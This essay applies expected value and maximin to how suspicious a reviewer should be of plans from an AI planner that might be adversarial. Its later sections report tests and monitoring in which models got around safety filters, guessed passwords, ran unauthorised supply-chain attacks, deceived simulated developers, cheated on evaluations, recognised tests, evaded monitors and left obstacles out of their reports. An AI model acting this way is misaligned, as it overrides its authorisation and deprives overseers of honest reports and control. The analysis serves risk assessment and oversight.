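# Maximin and expected value as rules for deciding how suspicious to be of AI advice

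## The choice a reviewer faces

Expected value and maximin are two rules for choosing between options when the result depends on something the chooser does not know. Expected value picks the option with the highest average payoff, weighting each possible payoff by its probability. Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The two rules often agree, but they disagree most over possibilities that are very bad and very unlikely. A person who approves or rejects plans from an AI system may face such a possibility, because the system might be deceiving them.

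### The planner and the reviewer

An AI system, the planner, proposes a plan, for example to build a factory or develop a drug, and people decide whether to carry it out. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, argued for organising advanced AI in roughly this way. In his scheme, generative models produce many proposals, separate evaluators help to select among them, and other systems carry out the selected steps within budgets and deadlines. He contrasts this with a single opaque agent that forms its plans internally and acts on them. People can read a written plan, compare it with rivals and reject it, and Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But he also warns that dividing the work does not limit how capable each system is, since a model of any capability could fill any of the roles. The planner may therefore plan far better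 than the people who read its plans. They can confirm that the quantities add up and that each step is legal, and still fail to foresee the steps' combined effect.

The reviewer also does not know what kind of planner wrote the plan. A fallible planner tries to help but makes mistakes. An adversarial planner has other goals and hides harm in its plans. Both have reason to write plans that look competent and helpful, so a plan's appearance is weak evidence of which kind wrote it.

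Real systems need not fall neatly into two types. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) model a person who is unsure how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and what options it can reach that she cannot. They point out that people routinely rely on advisers whose aims differ from their own, such as a financial adviser whose fees the client would rather not pay. Superior knowledge can make up for a difference in aims, though not always. In one of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances, so opening it is worth 2 to Alice on average. Bob can peek into another box and rule out one of the three values. But when he judges whether to open it, he either adds 4 to every payoff or subtracts 3, with equal chances. Across the twelve equally likely cases, Alice averages about 1.9 if Bob decides,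 so she does slightly better by opening her own box.

Bob's aims are only a little off. An adversarial planner is a much harsher case. The reviewer must choose a review posture, meaning how much suspicion to bring to a plan, before she knows whether the planner is adversarial, because the staff, time and tests for a serious review have to be in place when the plan arrives.

A reviewer can respond to an AI's plan in four ways. The first is to accept the plan and carry it out as it stands. The second is an error check, which looks for mistakes an honest planner makes, such as a wrong unit, an outdated figure or a forgotten dependency. The third is an adversarial review, in which the reviewer proceeds as if the plan hid harm, asks what else each step would make possible, and rejects steps that nobody can explain, including some that are harmless. The fourth is to decline the plan and use the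 one that people would have made without the AI.

A reviewer can miss a harmful plan or raise a false alarm over a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates the trade-off between these errors with an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Almost everyone would rather delay the flight and find the engine sound than take off and find it defective. People find it much harder to agree on how much evidence should trigger action against a chemical that may harm health. AI plans can resemble either case, depending on how much good the rejected plans would have done.

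### What the two rules need to know

Expected value needs two inputs, a probability for each possible state of the world and a number for how good each outcome would be. For an option $a$ and states $s$,

$$EV(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of the state and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of choosing $a$ in that state. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the chooser, and it is not the same as money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, recalls Bernoulli's observation of 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000. Each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. In a problem whose payoffs are utilities, the special pain of a ruinous loss is therefore already inside the number for that loss, and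 a reviewer who cites it again as a reason for caution counts it twice.

The same entry shows why the size of the numbers matters as well as their order. A walker can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, which averages to 4, so the walker should take it. If taking it is instead worth 4, and leaving it is worth 8 on a dry day and 2 on a wet one, the outcomes stay in the same order. But leaving it now averages 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

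Maximin gives the same answer in both versions. The worst that can happen with the umbrella is a dry walk with something to carry, the worst without it is a soaking, and so maximin favours the umbrella. It would still do so if the chance of rain were one in a million. In symbols, maximin picks the option with the largest value of $\min_s u(a,s)$, and no probability appears in that expression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on the rivals of expected utility, accordingly presents maximin as a rule for complete ignorance, where the chooser has no information at all about which state obtains. (Whether a reviewer is ever that ignorant, and what else would have to hold before maximin became reasonable, is a large part of the dispute.)

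The choice therefore depends a good deal on whether the reviewer has probabilities to work with. Decision theorists speak of risk when outcomes have known probabilities and of uncertainty when they do not. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty and held that the measurable kind is so different that it is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *From the casino to the jungle*, illustrates risk with a gambler at the roulette table and uncertainty with an explorer deciding whether to enter a jungle with unknown dangers. He argues that most of life is more like the jungle, although advisers on decisions commonly treat it like the casino.

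In the strict sense, where the probabilities are known, risk hardly exists outside textbooks. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, the only clear-cut cases are idealised devices such as dice and coins known to be fair. Treating any other problem as one of risk simplifies it, which is safer in some cases than in others. Engineers can infer the failure rate of a familiar component from long, documented use, but for a new type of component they have only expert guesses that need constant updating. A reviewer of AI plans may have both kinds of number. She can count a planner's honest mistakes, since they come to light sooner or later, but her count will always leave out successful deceptions because they go undetected.

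### A worked example

The example below assigns probabilities to what each kind of planner will do, but not to which kind the reviewer is facing.

Suppose that a fallible planner's plan is good 90% of the time, with a payoff of +100, and flawed 10% of the time, with a payoff of −200. An adversarial planner's plan always hides a harm of −10,000. Declining means using the human plan, which is worth 0. Either form of review has a cost, catches some share of the bad plans (its detection rate) and wrongly rejects some of the good ones:

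| Review posture | Cost | Honest flaws caught | Hidden harms caught | Good plans wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Error check | 2 | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Adversarial review | 15 | 95% | 60% | 25% |

When a reviewer rejects a plan, they use the human plan instead and do not recover the resources spent on the review. Nobody repairs a rejected plan or sends it back for another try.

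Take an error check on a fallible planner. A plan is good and survives the check with probability 0.90 × 0.95, which contributes 0.855 × 100 = 85.5. It is flawed and slips through with probability 0.10 × 0.20, which contributes 0.02 × (−200) = −4. In the remaining 12.5% of cases the reviewer rejects the plan and gets 0. Subtracting the cost of 2 leaves 85.5 − 4 − 2 = 79.5. The same steps fill in the rest of the table:

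| Review posture | Expected payoff, fallible planner | Expected payoff, adversarial planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 70 | −10,000 |
| Error check | 79.5 | −9,002 |
| Adversarial review | 51.5 | −4,015 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

All of these numbers are invented to show how the rules work. They are not estimates of how often AI systems err or deceive, or of what reviewers catch. Setting the value of declining at 0 also makes caution look better than it would in practice, since human plans go wrong too.

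Accepting a plan unread does worse than an error check against either planner, so no sensible rule will choose it. Against a fallible planner, the best of the other three postures is the error check, followed by adversarial review and then declining, and this order reverses against an adversarial planner. Moving from an error check to adversarial review loses 28 points if the planner is honest. The heavier review takes 13 more points to run and rejects good plans worth another 18, and it recovers only 3 by catching more honest flaws. If the planner is adversarial, the same move saves 4,987 points.

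Applying maximin to this table requires a convention, because the entries are averages and a strict reading of the rule compares single outcomes. The worst single outcome is −10,000 for accepting, −10,002 for an error check that misses the harm, and −10,015 for an adversarial review that misses it. On this reading, maximin would still favour declining, but among the other three postures it would prefer no review at all, because in the worst case any review misses the harm and only adds to the loss. That is a poor way to compare reviews. The example gives probabilities within each column but none for the columns themselves, so it makes more sense to average within columns and apply maximin across them.

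If a reviewer assigns equal probabilities to the possible states and compares average payoffs, the result can depend on how the states are listed. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) illustrates this with two options. The first pays 8 in one state and 2 in another, while the second pays 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. But if the second state is divided into two duplicates and each of the three resulting states gets a probability of one third, the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option wins, even though only the list has changed. Similarly, a reviewer who listed nine kinds of fallible planner and one adversarial kind would put the chance of deception at 10% instead of 50%, without having learned anything about the planner.

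The choice of posture depends on the decision rule as well as the table, because the two rules treat the adversarial column differently. Expected value multiplies that column by the probability that the planner is adversarial. If that probability is small enough, the column hardly matters and the error check has the highest expected value. The recommended posture changes at the break-even probabilities. Maximin gives the column full weight as long as an adversarial planner is possible. The values in that column are −10,000, −9,002, −4,015 and 0, so a reviewer following maximin declines, even if the planner was honest from the start and declining gives up 79.5 points on every plan.

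## Weighing suspicion by expected value

Let $p$ be the probability that the planner is adversarial. The expected value of a review posture is $(1-p)$ times its payoff with a fallible planner plus $p$ times its payoff with an adversarial one. For the error check, that comes to

$$79.5(1-p) - 9{,}002p = 79.5 - 9{,}081.5p.$$

The same sum gives $51.5 - 4{,}066.5p$ for adversarial review, $70 - 10{,}070p$ for accepting the plan unread, and 0 for declining it.

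When $p$ is zero, the error check has the highest value of the options, but its value falls more than twice as fast as that of adversarial review as $p$ rises. The two are equal when $28 = 5{,}015p$, or $p$ is about 0.56%. The value of adversarial review falls to 0, the value of declining, when $p$ reaches $51.5/4{,}066.5$, or about 1.27%. A reviewer who maximizes expected value therefore checks for errors when $p$ is below 0.56%, reviews the plan adversarially, as if it hid harm, when $p$ is between 0.56% and 1.27%, and declines it when $p$ is higher. She never accepts a plan unread, because the error check has a higher value with either planner.

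These are small probabilities. A reviewer who is 98% sure that the planner is honest should still decline its plan. To see why, suppose that moving to a more suspicious posture costs $C$ points if the planner is honest and saves $S$ points if it is adversarial. The break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+S}.$$

Moving from an error check to adversarial review loses 28 points if the planner is not adversarial and saves 4,987 points, about 178 times as much, if it is. A 1 in 179 chance that the planner is adversarial is therefore enough to justify the move.

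### How the break-even points move

The table below shows the range of $p$ in which adversarial review is the best posture when one number in the example changes and the others stay the same. The error check is best below that range, and declining is best above it.

| Change to the example | Adversarial review is best from | to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.56% | 1.27% |
| Hidden harm of −1,000 | 5.4% | 11% |
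| Hidden harm of −100,000 | 0.056% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial review catches 90% of hidden harms | 0.35% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial review catches 30% of hidden harms | never | never |
| Error check catches 30% of hidden harms | 0.93% | 1.27% |
| Adversarial review wrongly rejects 10% of good plans | 0.29% | 1.6% |

If the harm is ten times larger, both break-even probabilities are about ten times smaller, so the same planner can deserve different treatment for different plans. If $p$ is 1%, an error check is enough for a plan that could hide a harm of 1,000. A plan that could hide a harm of 10,000 calls for adversarial review, and the reviewer should decline a plan that could hide a harm of 100,000.

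A better detection rate widens the range of $p$ in which adversarial review is the best choice, at both ends. The reviewer should switch to it at lower values of $p$, and she should keep using it at higher values where she would otherwise have declined, so better detection lets her use more of the AI's plans. If adversarial review catches less than about 42% of hidden harms, or wrongly rejects more than about 43% of good plans, it is never the best choice, and she should go straight from error checks to declining when $p$ passes 0.88%. A review that rejects that many good plans has too little advantage over declining, which takes no effort.

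### Why follow the average at all?

One argument for expected value appeals to the long run. If someone takes the same gamble many times, her average result will almost certainly come close to the gamble's expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility lists several objections, including that people make many important decisions only once or a few times, and that the argument requires the trials to be independent.

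When one AI system writes many plans, a reviewer can't treat the risk that each comes from an adversarial planner as independent. If the system writes a thousand plans and $p$ is 0.5%, she has a 99.5% chance of facing no harmful plans from an adversarial planner and a 0.5% chance of facing a thousand, so she should not expect to see about five.

Most defenders of maximising expected utility rely on representation theorems. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, a survey of the field, calls these theorems the source of the most compelling arguments for the rule. They start from axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences, and prove that anyone whose preferences meet the axioms ranks options exactly as if she were maximising expected utility.

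John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1944, for gambles with known probabilities. It has four axioms. Completeness means she either prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, provided the other 90% is the same in both gambles.

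An error check is better than declining if the planner is honest and far worse if it is adversarial. By the continuity axiom, there must then be a break-even probability of an adversarial planner, at which the reviewer is indifferent between the two. For an expected-value maximiser, it is 0.88%. A reviewer who follows maximin has no break-even probability, because they switch to declining as soon as the chance of an adversarial planner is above zero, so they violate continuity.

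Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but nobody gives the reviewer a value for $p$. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities from preferences. Suppose she can choose between a ticket that wins a prize if the planner is adversarial and one that wins the same prize if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls, five of them red. If she does not care which ticket she gets, her $p$ is 0.5%. Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result when some event does not occur, her choice between them should depend only on what happens when it does.

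### What goes wrong for a reviewer who breaks the axioms

The axioms themselves need a defence. The usual one is that people who break them can end up making dominated choices, which leave them worse off than another available choice would, however the world turns out. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends expected utility this way in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). His simplest case is a person whose preferences run in a circle. For example, a reviewer might prefer declining to an error check, adversarial review to declining, and an error check to adversarial review. If she has an error check booked, she will swap it for declining, swap declining for adversarial review, and then pay a small fee to swap adversarial review for an error check. She ends up with her original booking and less money.

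A reviewer who violates the sure-thing principle can lose money in a similar way. Suppose a committee may cancel her project tomorrow, and she must book a review today in case it goes ahead. If she knew it was going ahead, she would want an error check. But while cancellation is still possible, she prefers an adversarial review, even though cancellation would have the same result under either booking. She starts with an error check booked and pays a fee to change it. The committee then lets the project go ahead, and she pays a second fee to change it back. Keeping her first booking would have given her the same review and saved both fees, or saved one fee if the committee had cancelled.

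She could avoid the loss by thinking ahead, or by making a plan and sticking to it after her preferences change. Philosophers call the second policy resolute choice, and Gustafsson spends a chapter arguing against it. He claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity, the axiom that maximin most plainly violates. A reviewer who refuses to trade any chance of catastrophe for ordinary gains is therefore harder to catch in a money pump than one whose preferences are circular.

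Critics have rejected each of the four axioms:

- Against completeness, some philosophers hold that a person may be unable to rank two very different goods, such as a career in the army and one in the priesthood. She is not indifferent between them either, since a slightly higher army salary would not settle the matter. A reviewer may feel the same about a delayed medicine and a small extra chance of disaster.
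- Against transitivity, Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to a machine with a thousand settings, who gets $10,000 each time he turns up the electric current by an amount too small to feel. Each step looks worth taking, but the last setting is agony that no sum could make up for.
- Against continuity, a person may regard some outcome as infinitely good or bad, in which case no finite gain can balance even a small chance of it.
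- Against independence, critics cite a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. But most also prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of \$1 million added to both sides, so by independence the preference should not reverse.

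Some defenders of expected utility answer Allais by redescribing the outcomes. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply getting nothing, because it includes regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility reports the worry that if people may redescribe outcomes freely, the axioms no longer rule anything out.

The theorems also have limits unrelated to these cases. Savage had to assume that a person has preferences over a huge range of acts, including one that brings total bliss to everyone even in a world where a meteor has wiped out humanity. Several philosophers have also objected that a person whom a theorist can describe as maximising expected utility need not really have those probabilities and utilities, because other descriptions fit her preferences equally well. The theorems still give a reviewer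 good reason to make her choices consistent with each other, but they give her weaker reason to think that she must accept a small chance of catastrophe in exchange for some benefit, because that conclusion depends on the continuity assumption.

### Delegating to an AI whose aims differ

The worked example has only two kinds of planner, and the adversarial kind is always harmful. Herrmann and colleagues apply expected value to the cases in between, where an AI is better informed than its potential user but has slightly different goals. They ask when the user should let the AI decide for her. Their answer depends on the AI's accuracy, its value alignment and its reach, meaning which problems it can access and what it can do about them.

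They begin with an AI that shares her goals and differs only in its beliefs. For this case they use a theorem from Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*. A person should be willing to hand over every possible decision to an expert if and only if she totally trusts the expert. Total trust means that for any quantity $X$ and any threshold $t$,

$$E_{\text{person}}\left[X \mid E_{\text{expert}}(X) \ge t\right] \ge t.$$

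In words, if she learned that the expert's estimate of $X$ was at least $t$, her own estimate would be at least $t$ too. The expert need not be certain of anything, including its own reliability. Suppose she thinks two possibilities equally likely, and the expert would give the first a probability of 90% if it is true and the second 80% if it is true. She should let the expert make every decision for her. Suppose instead that the expert always gives 80% to the false possibility. If it bets one point for her on which possibility is true, she is sure to lose the point, whereas she would break even on average by betting for herself.

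Total trust covers every subject, and few real advisers deserve trust that broad. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

When the AI's goals may also differ from hers, she needs to meet a much stronger condition to be willing to delegate everything. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should be willing only if, after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, she would find that it shared all her strict preferences between acts. Suppose that, on learning the AI had certain beliefs and values, she would prefer act $a$ to act $b$ and the AI would not. Then she could face a decision between two options that match $a$ and $b$ if the AI has those beliefs and values and are identical otherwise. The AI might choose the wrong option, and its choice makes no difference in any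 other case, so she does better to make that decision herself. The theorem assumes that she could face any such combination of acts, that the AI knows its own beliefs and values, and that it might choose either way when it is indifferent.

Much weaker conditions are enough, though, to justify delegating a limited range of decisions. In one of their examples, a woman thinks rain is 50% likely. Her adviser will put the chance at 60% if it is going to rain and at 40% if it is not. She should let the adviser decide any bet on rain, whatever the odds. Yet if she learned the adviser's estimate was 60%, she would know it was going to rain and would want to take bets that the adviser would turn down as too expensive.

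The box example from the previous section shows how accuracy and alignment trade off. Bob can rule out one of the three values that Alice's box might hold, but he values the payoff either 4 too high or 3 too low. The table lists what Alice gets in each of the twelve equally likely cases if Bob decides. She gets 0 when he leaves the box shut.

| Value in the box | Value that Bob rules out | Alice's payoff if Bob adds 4 | Alice's payoff if Bob subtracts 3 |
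| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

When Bob adds 4, he opens the box every time, just as Alice would, and his information goes to waste. When he subtracts 3, he opens it only if he has ruled out −5. That saves Alice from every loss but also costs her some of the gains. The payoffs add up to 23, so Alice averages 23/12 if Bob decides and 24/12 if she opens the box herself. A Bob with the same information and no bias would earn her 28/12. His information is therefore worth 4/12 to her and his misalignment costs her 5/12. (The gain total that Herrmann and colleagues print in their main text, 32/12, does not match their own list of the twelve cases, where the gains add up to 43/12. Alice should keep the decision on either figure.)

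Reach can outweigh a difference of this size. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob share the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each is given one of their available boxes at random and opens it only when its average payoff is not negative, Alice gets about 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.9. Bob could charge Alice a fee of 1, which would make him slightly misaligned, and she should still hire him. They point out that she might even gain from a Bob who was trying to harm her, if the worst he could do with his options was better for her than the best she could do with hers. But an AI with more options may also have far worse ones, such as the option worth −10,000 that the adversarial planner has in the worked example.

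### Where the numbers come from

None of these results gives the reviewer a value for $p$. One reviewer may put it at one in a million and her colleague at 20%, and both can satisfy every axiom. Under the expected-value rule, one should then run an error check and the other should decline.

In the worked example, the range in which adversarial review is best runs from 0.56% to 1.27%, so its upper end is only a little over twice its lower end. A reviewer who knows $p$ only to within a factor of ten cannot tell from the rule which posture to adopt. Mistakes in either direction are expensive. If she thinks that $p$ is 0.1% when it is really 2%, she runs an error check and loses 102 points on average, when she could have declined and lost nothing. If she makes the opposite mistake, she declines a plan that would have been worth 70 points with an error check. (Whether anyone could estimate the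 chance of deception that closely is a separate question.)

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) includes a model of people who underestimate how far an AI's choices differ from the ones they would want. In the model, a person can let the AI choose, accept a loss to study the problem and then choose perfectly, or take a default action without studying it. Suppose she would lose 4 on average by letting the AI choose and 1 by taking the default. If she knew this, she would never let the AI choose. But losses in the model grow with the square of the gap between the AI's choice and the ideal one, so if she thinks the gap is 40% of its true size, she expects to lose only 0.64. If she would lose more than that by studying the problem, she follows expected value correctly, but with a wrong estimate, and lets the AI choose. She then loses four times as much on average as she would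 have with the default.

A defender of expected value can reply that the alternatives rest on no better information. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, grants that assigning probabilities is inexact and somewhat arbitrary, but he thinks assuming a single result is even more arbitrary. He imagines two new pesticides with one preliminary study each. The first looks very likely to cause cancer, and the second shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumed the worst about both would spend as much on controlling the second as the first, while one who used even rough probabilities would put most of the effort into the first. This is a good argument for using the evidence one has, but it works less well for a reviewer with hardly any evidence about $p$, whose estimate may be little more than a guess.

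The detection rates are just as uncertain and easier to overlook. Suppose $p$ is 1% and the reviewer believes adversarial review catches 60% of hidden harms. She expects to gain 10.8 points, so she goes ahead. If it actually catches 30%, she loses 19.2 points on average and should have declined. She can test her review on harms that colleagues have planted, but the result will be too optimistic if an adversarial planner uses knowledge of her methods to hide its harms where she is least likely to look.

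## Whether the chance of deception can be estimated

In the worked example, a reviewer who follows expected value has to know whether $p$, the chance that the planner is adversarial, is below 0.56%, above 1.27% or in between. Defenders of maximin often argue that nobody can know this. AI developers and government testers now publish a great deal about how AI systems misbehave, which raises the question of how far their findings narrow $p$ down.

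Much of the published evidence does not measure $p$, the probability that the planner whose plan is under review would hide harm in it when the plan mattered. Tests give a misbehaviour rate, which is the share of runs in which a model did something forbidden. A developer's risk rating is an overall judgement, usually in words, of how likely the model is to cause serious harm. A model might break rules in a third of its test runs and never deceive the person it works for, while another might pass every test because it recognised them as tests.

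### What a developer's rating covers

AI companies publish a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for the models the company released before Claude Mythos Preview. Alignment risk here means the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes that are substantially enabled by misaligned actions" by Anthropic's models.

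That risk can be much smaller than $p$. A harmful outcome requires a model inclined to cause harm, an opportunity, and a failure of the safeguards. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is inclined to cause harm and a 2% chance that it would succeed if it were. The risk of a harmful outcome is then 0.1%, which a developer could fairly call very low, even though $p$ is 5%. If a reviewer used 0.1% as her $p$ and then multiplied it by the chance that her own review would miss the harm, she would be counting some of the safeguards twice.

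Anthropic reasons largely by comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. It argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no more worrying behaviour. The Fable 5 rating updated an assessment of Mythos Preview, so a mistake in that first assessment could carry through to both later ones.

Anthropic also has direct evidence from monitoring its internal use of Opus 5. The monitoring caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. An unfinished version of the model, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Such attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs. Anthropic judges that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, and it found no overtly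 malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

A rate per output is hard to turn into a rate per plan. If a plan took a thousand outputs to write, and each independently had a 0.01% chance of including such an attempt, 9.5% of plans would include at least one. These attempts also fit neither kind of planner in the worked example, because a model that breaks a rule to get the user's job done is neither making an honest mistake nor pursuing other ends.

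Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, gives more of the argument behind such ratings. The company starts from prior expectations, based on its experience with previous models and the incentives in training. It then adds the results of its alignment tests and argues that the model could not have undermined those tests, partly because the model is unreliable on complex tasks. This reason becomes weaker as models improve, and it would be hard to apply to a planner that plans better than people do.

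The ratings are also too coarse for the reviewer's purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk "very low", but adds that it is higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so the risk can rise while the label stays the same. Even if the label did refer to $p$, one reader might take "very low" to mean 1% and another 0.01%. In the worked example, the first reader should use adversarial review and the second an error check.

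### What the tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, the testers used difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real network.

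Astra often attacked software projects outside its assignment and used false identities to deceive their simulated developers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5. After AISI changed the instructions to limit the task to certain named components of the local system, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

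Setting $p$ at 29.2% would be a mistake. The testers had built a situation in which breaking the rules was tempting, and had switched off the filters meant to block this kind of activity. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two earlier models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is alarming, but a planner that asks before it attacks is not hiding the attack from the person in charge.

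AISI says the main limitation of the results is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. It still thinks Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside one. Other models had already done so in a separate exercise. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and later found that agents in 10 of those runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters off, took the other two.

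Milder rule-breaking is common. AISI reports cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The technology news site The Decoder gives the rates for five models, which used shortcuts or forbidden actions in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of its runs but completed no attacks in the simulation that Astra often failed. A reviewer evidently cannot look up a single misbehaviour rate for a model, because the rate depends on which misbehaviour the test encourages.

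Some tests come closer to the reviewer's situation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also measured the models' ability and tendency to tell a test from real use. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues ran a later round with four Claude models and found no case of a model starting sabotage unprompted. They added a second test that starts partway through a task, after earlier steps have already begun to undermine the research, to see whether the model carries on. This makes it possible to study sabotage even in a model that rarely or never starts it.

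Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company explained in late September 2026 that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The second fault bears more directly on $p$ than most test results do, because a reviewer relies partly on the planner's own account of its plan. The decision shows that OpenAI can notice such faults and act on them. But a developer that withholds visibly misbehaving models will still release any that hide their misbehaviour well, along with the honest ones.

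OpenAI released a successor in November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with it. In passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. thezvi argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His worry is reasonable, although a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it.

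### How far a test result should move the estimate

A test result should change $p$ only to the extent that adversarial planners are more or less likely than fallible ones to produce it. In symbols, if $D$ is the test result,

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{adversarial})}{P(D \mid \text{fallible})}.$$

Suppose a reviewer starts with $p$ at 0.5% and learns that the planner broke the rules in a test. If adversarial planners are three times as likely as fallible ones to do this, $p$ rises to about 1.5%, and she should go straight from an error check to declining. If overeager but well-meaning planners break rules as often as adversarial ones, $p$ stays at 0.5%. She can't tell which is true from AISI's 29.2%, because that figure describes one model, and nobody has a set of known adversarial planners to compare it with.

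Good test results are also less informative than they look, because some adversarial planners may recognise the tests and behave well in them. Suppose $p$, the chance that the planner is adversarial, starts at 1%, and half of all adversarial planners recognise every test. The other half misbehave in 5% of test runs, and fallible planners never do. A hundred clean runs almost rule out the planners that sometimes misbehave, and bring $p$ down to 0.51%. A million more would bring it down only to 0.50%, because planners that recognise every test would pass those too. If nine in ten adversarial planners could recognise every test, no number of clean runs would bring $p$ below 0.90%.

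A good record in real use has the same weakness. An adversarial planner may write honest plans for years if it gains more by saving its deception for an important one. The economist John Maynard Keynes observed that people with no basis for a probability tend to treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants. A reviewer who has approved 500 AI plans without a disaster knows that her planner does not put immediate, obvious harm in every plan. She has learned much less about what it would do if the next plan gave it control of something valuable.

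Testers can lower this floor by making tests harder to recognise. Anthropic, for example, saw elevated test awareness in Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models. It responded by testing the model on real company code and on situations taken from real sessions, and considers it unlikely that the awareness significantly undermined its conclusions. How much such methods lower $p$ depends on the share of adversarial planners that would still recognise the tests, which also has to be guessed.

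### Detection rates need evidence too

The best posture depends on $p$ and on how often each kind of review catches hidden harm. Much of the published evidence concerns automated monitors, and some of it is discouraging. In two tests of how well a model can misbehave without a monitor noticing, Anthropic found that Opus 5 went undetected more often than some recent models, though less often than Mythos Preview. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. AISI warns that monitoring could become less reliable as models become harder to oversee.

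A human reviewer would have to measure her own detection rate, which takes many trials. Suppose colleagues plant 20 harms in AI plans and she catches 12. Her observed rate is 60%, as in the worked example, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Her true rate could therefore be below about 42%, and at such rates adversarial review is never the best posture.

If she caught 60 out of 100, the interval would be about 50% to 70%. At 50%, adversarial review is best when $p$ is between 0.70% and 1.02%. At 70%, it is best when $p$ is between 0.47% and 1.68%. This estimate is precise enough to be useful, but only for harms like the planted ones. Her colleagues can plant only harms they think of, and a better planner may find others.

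### Why many plans do not spread the risk

An insurer can predict its losses because house fires are mostly independent. Honest errors in AI plans are partly independent too. One plan may have a wrong unit and the next a forgotten dependency, although a planner that relies on an outdated figure may repeat the error in every plan that uses the figure. But if one copy of a model is disposed to deceive, the other copies may be too, because they all come from the same training.

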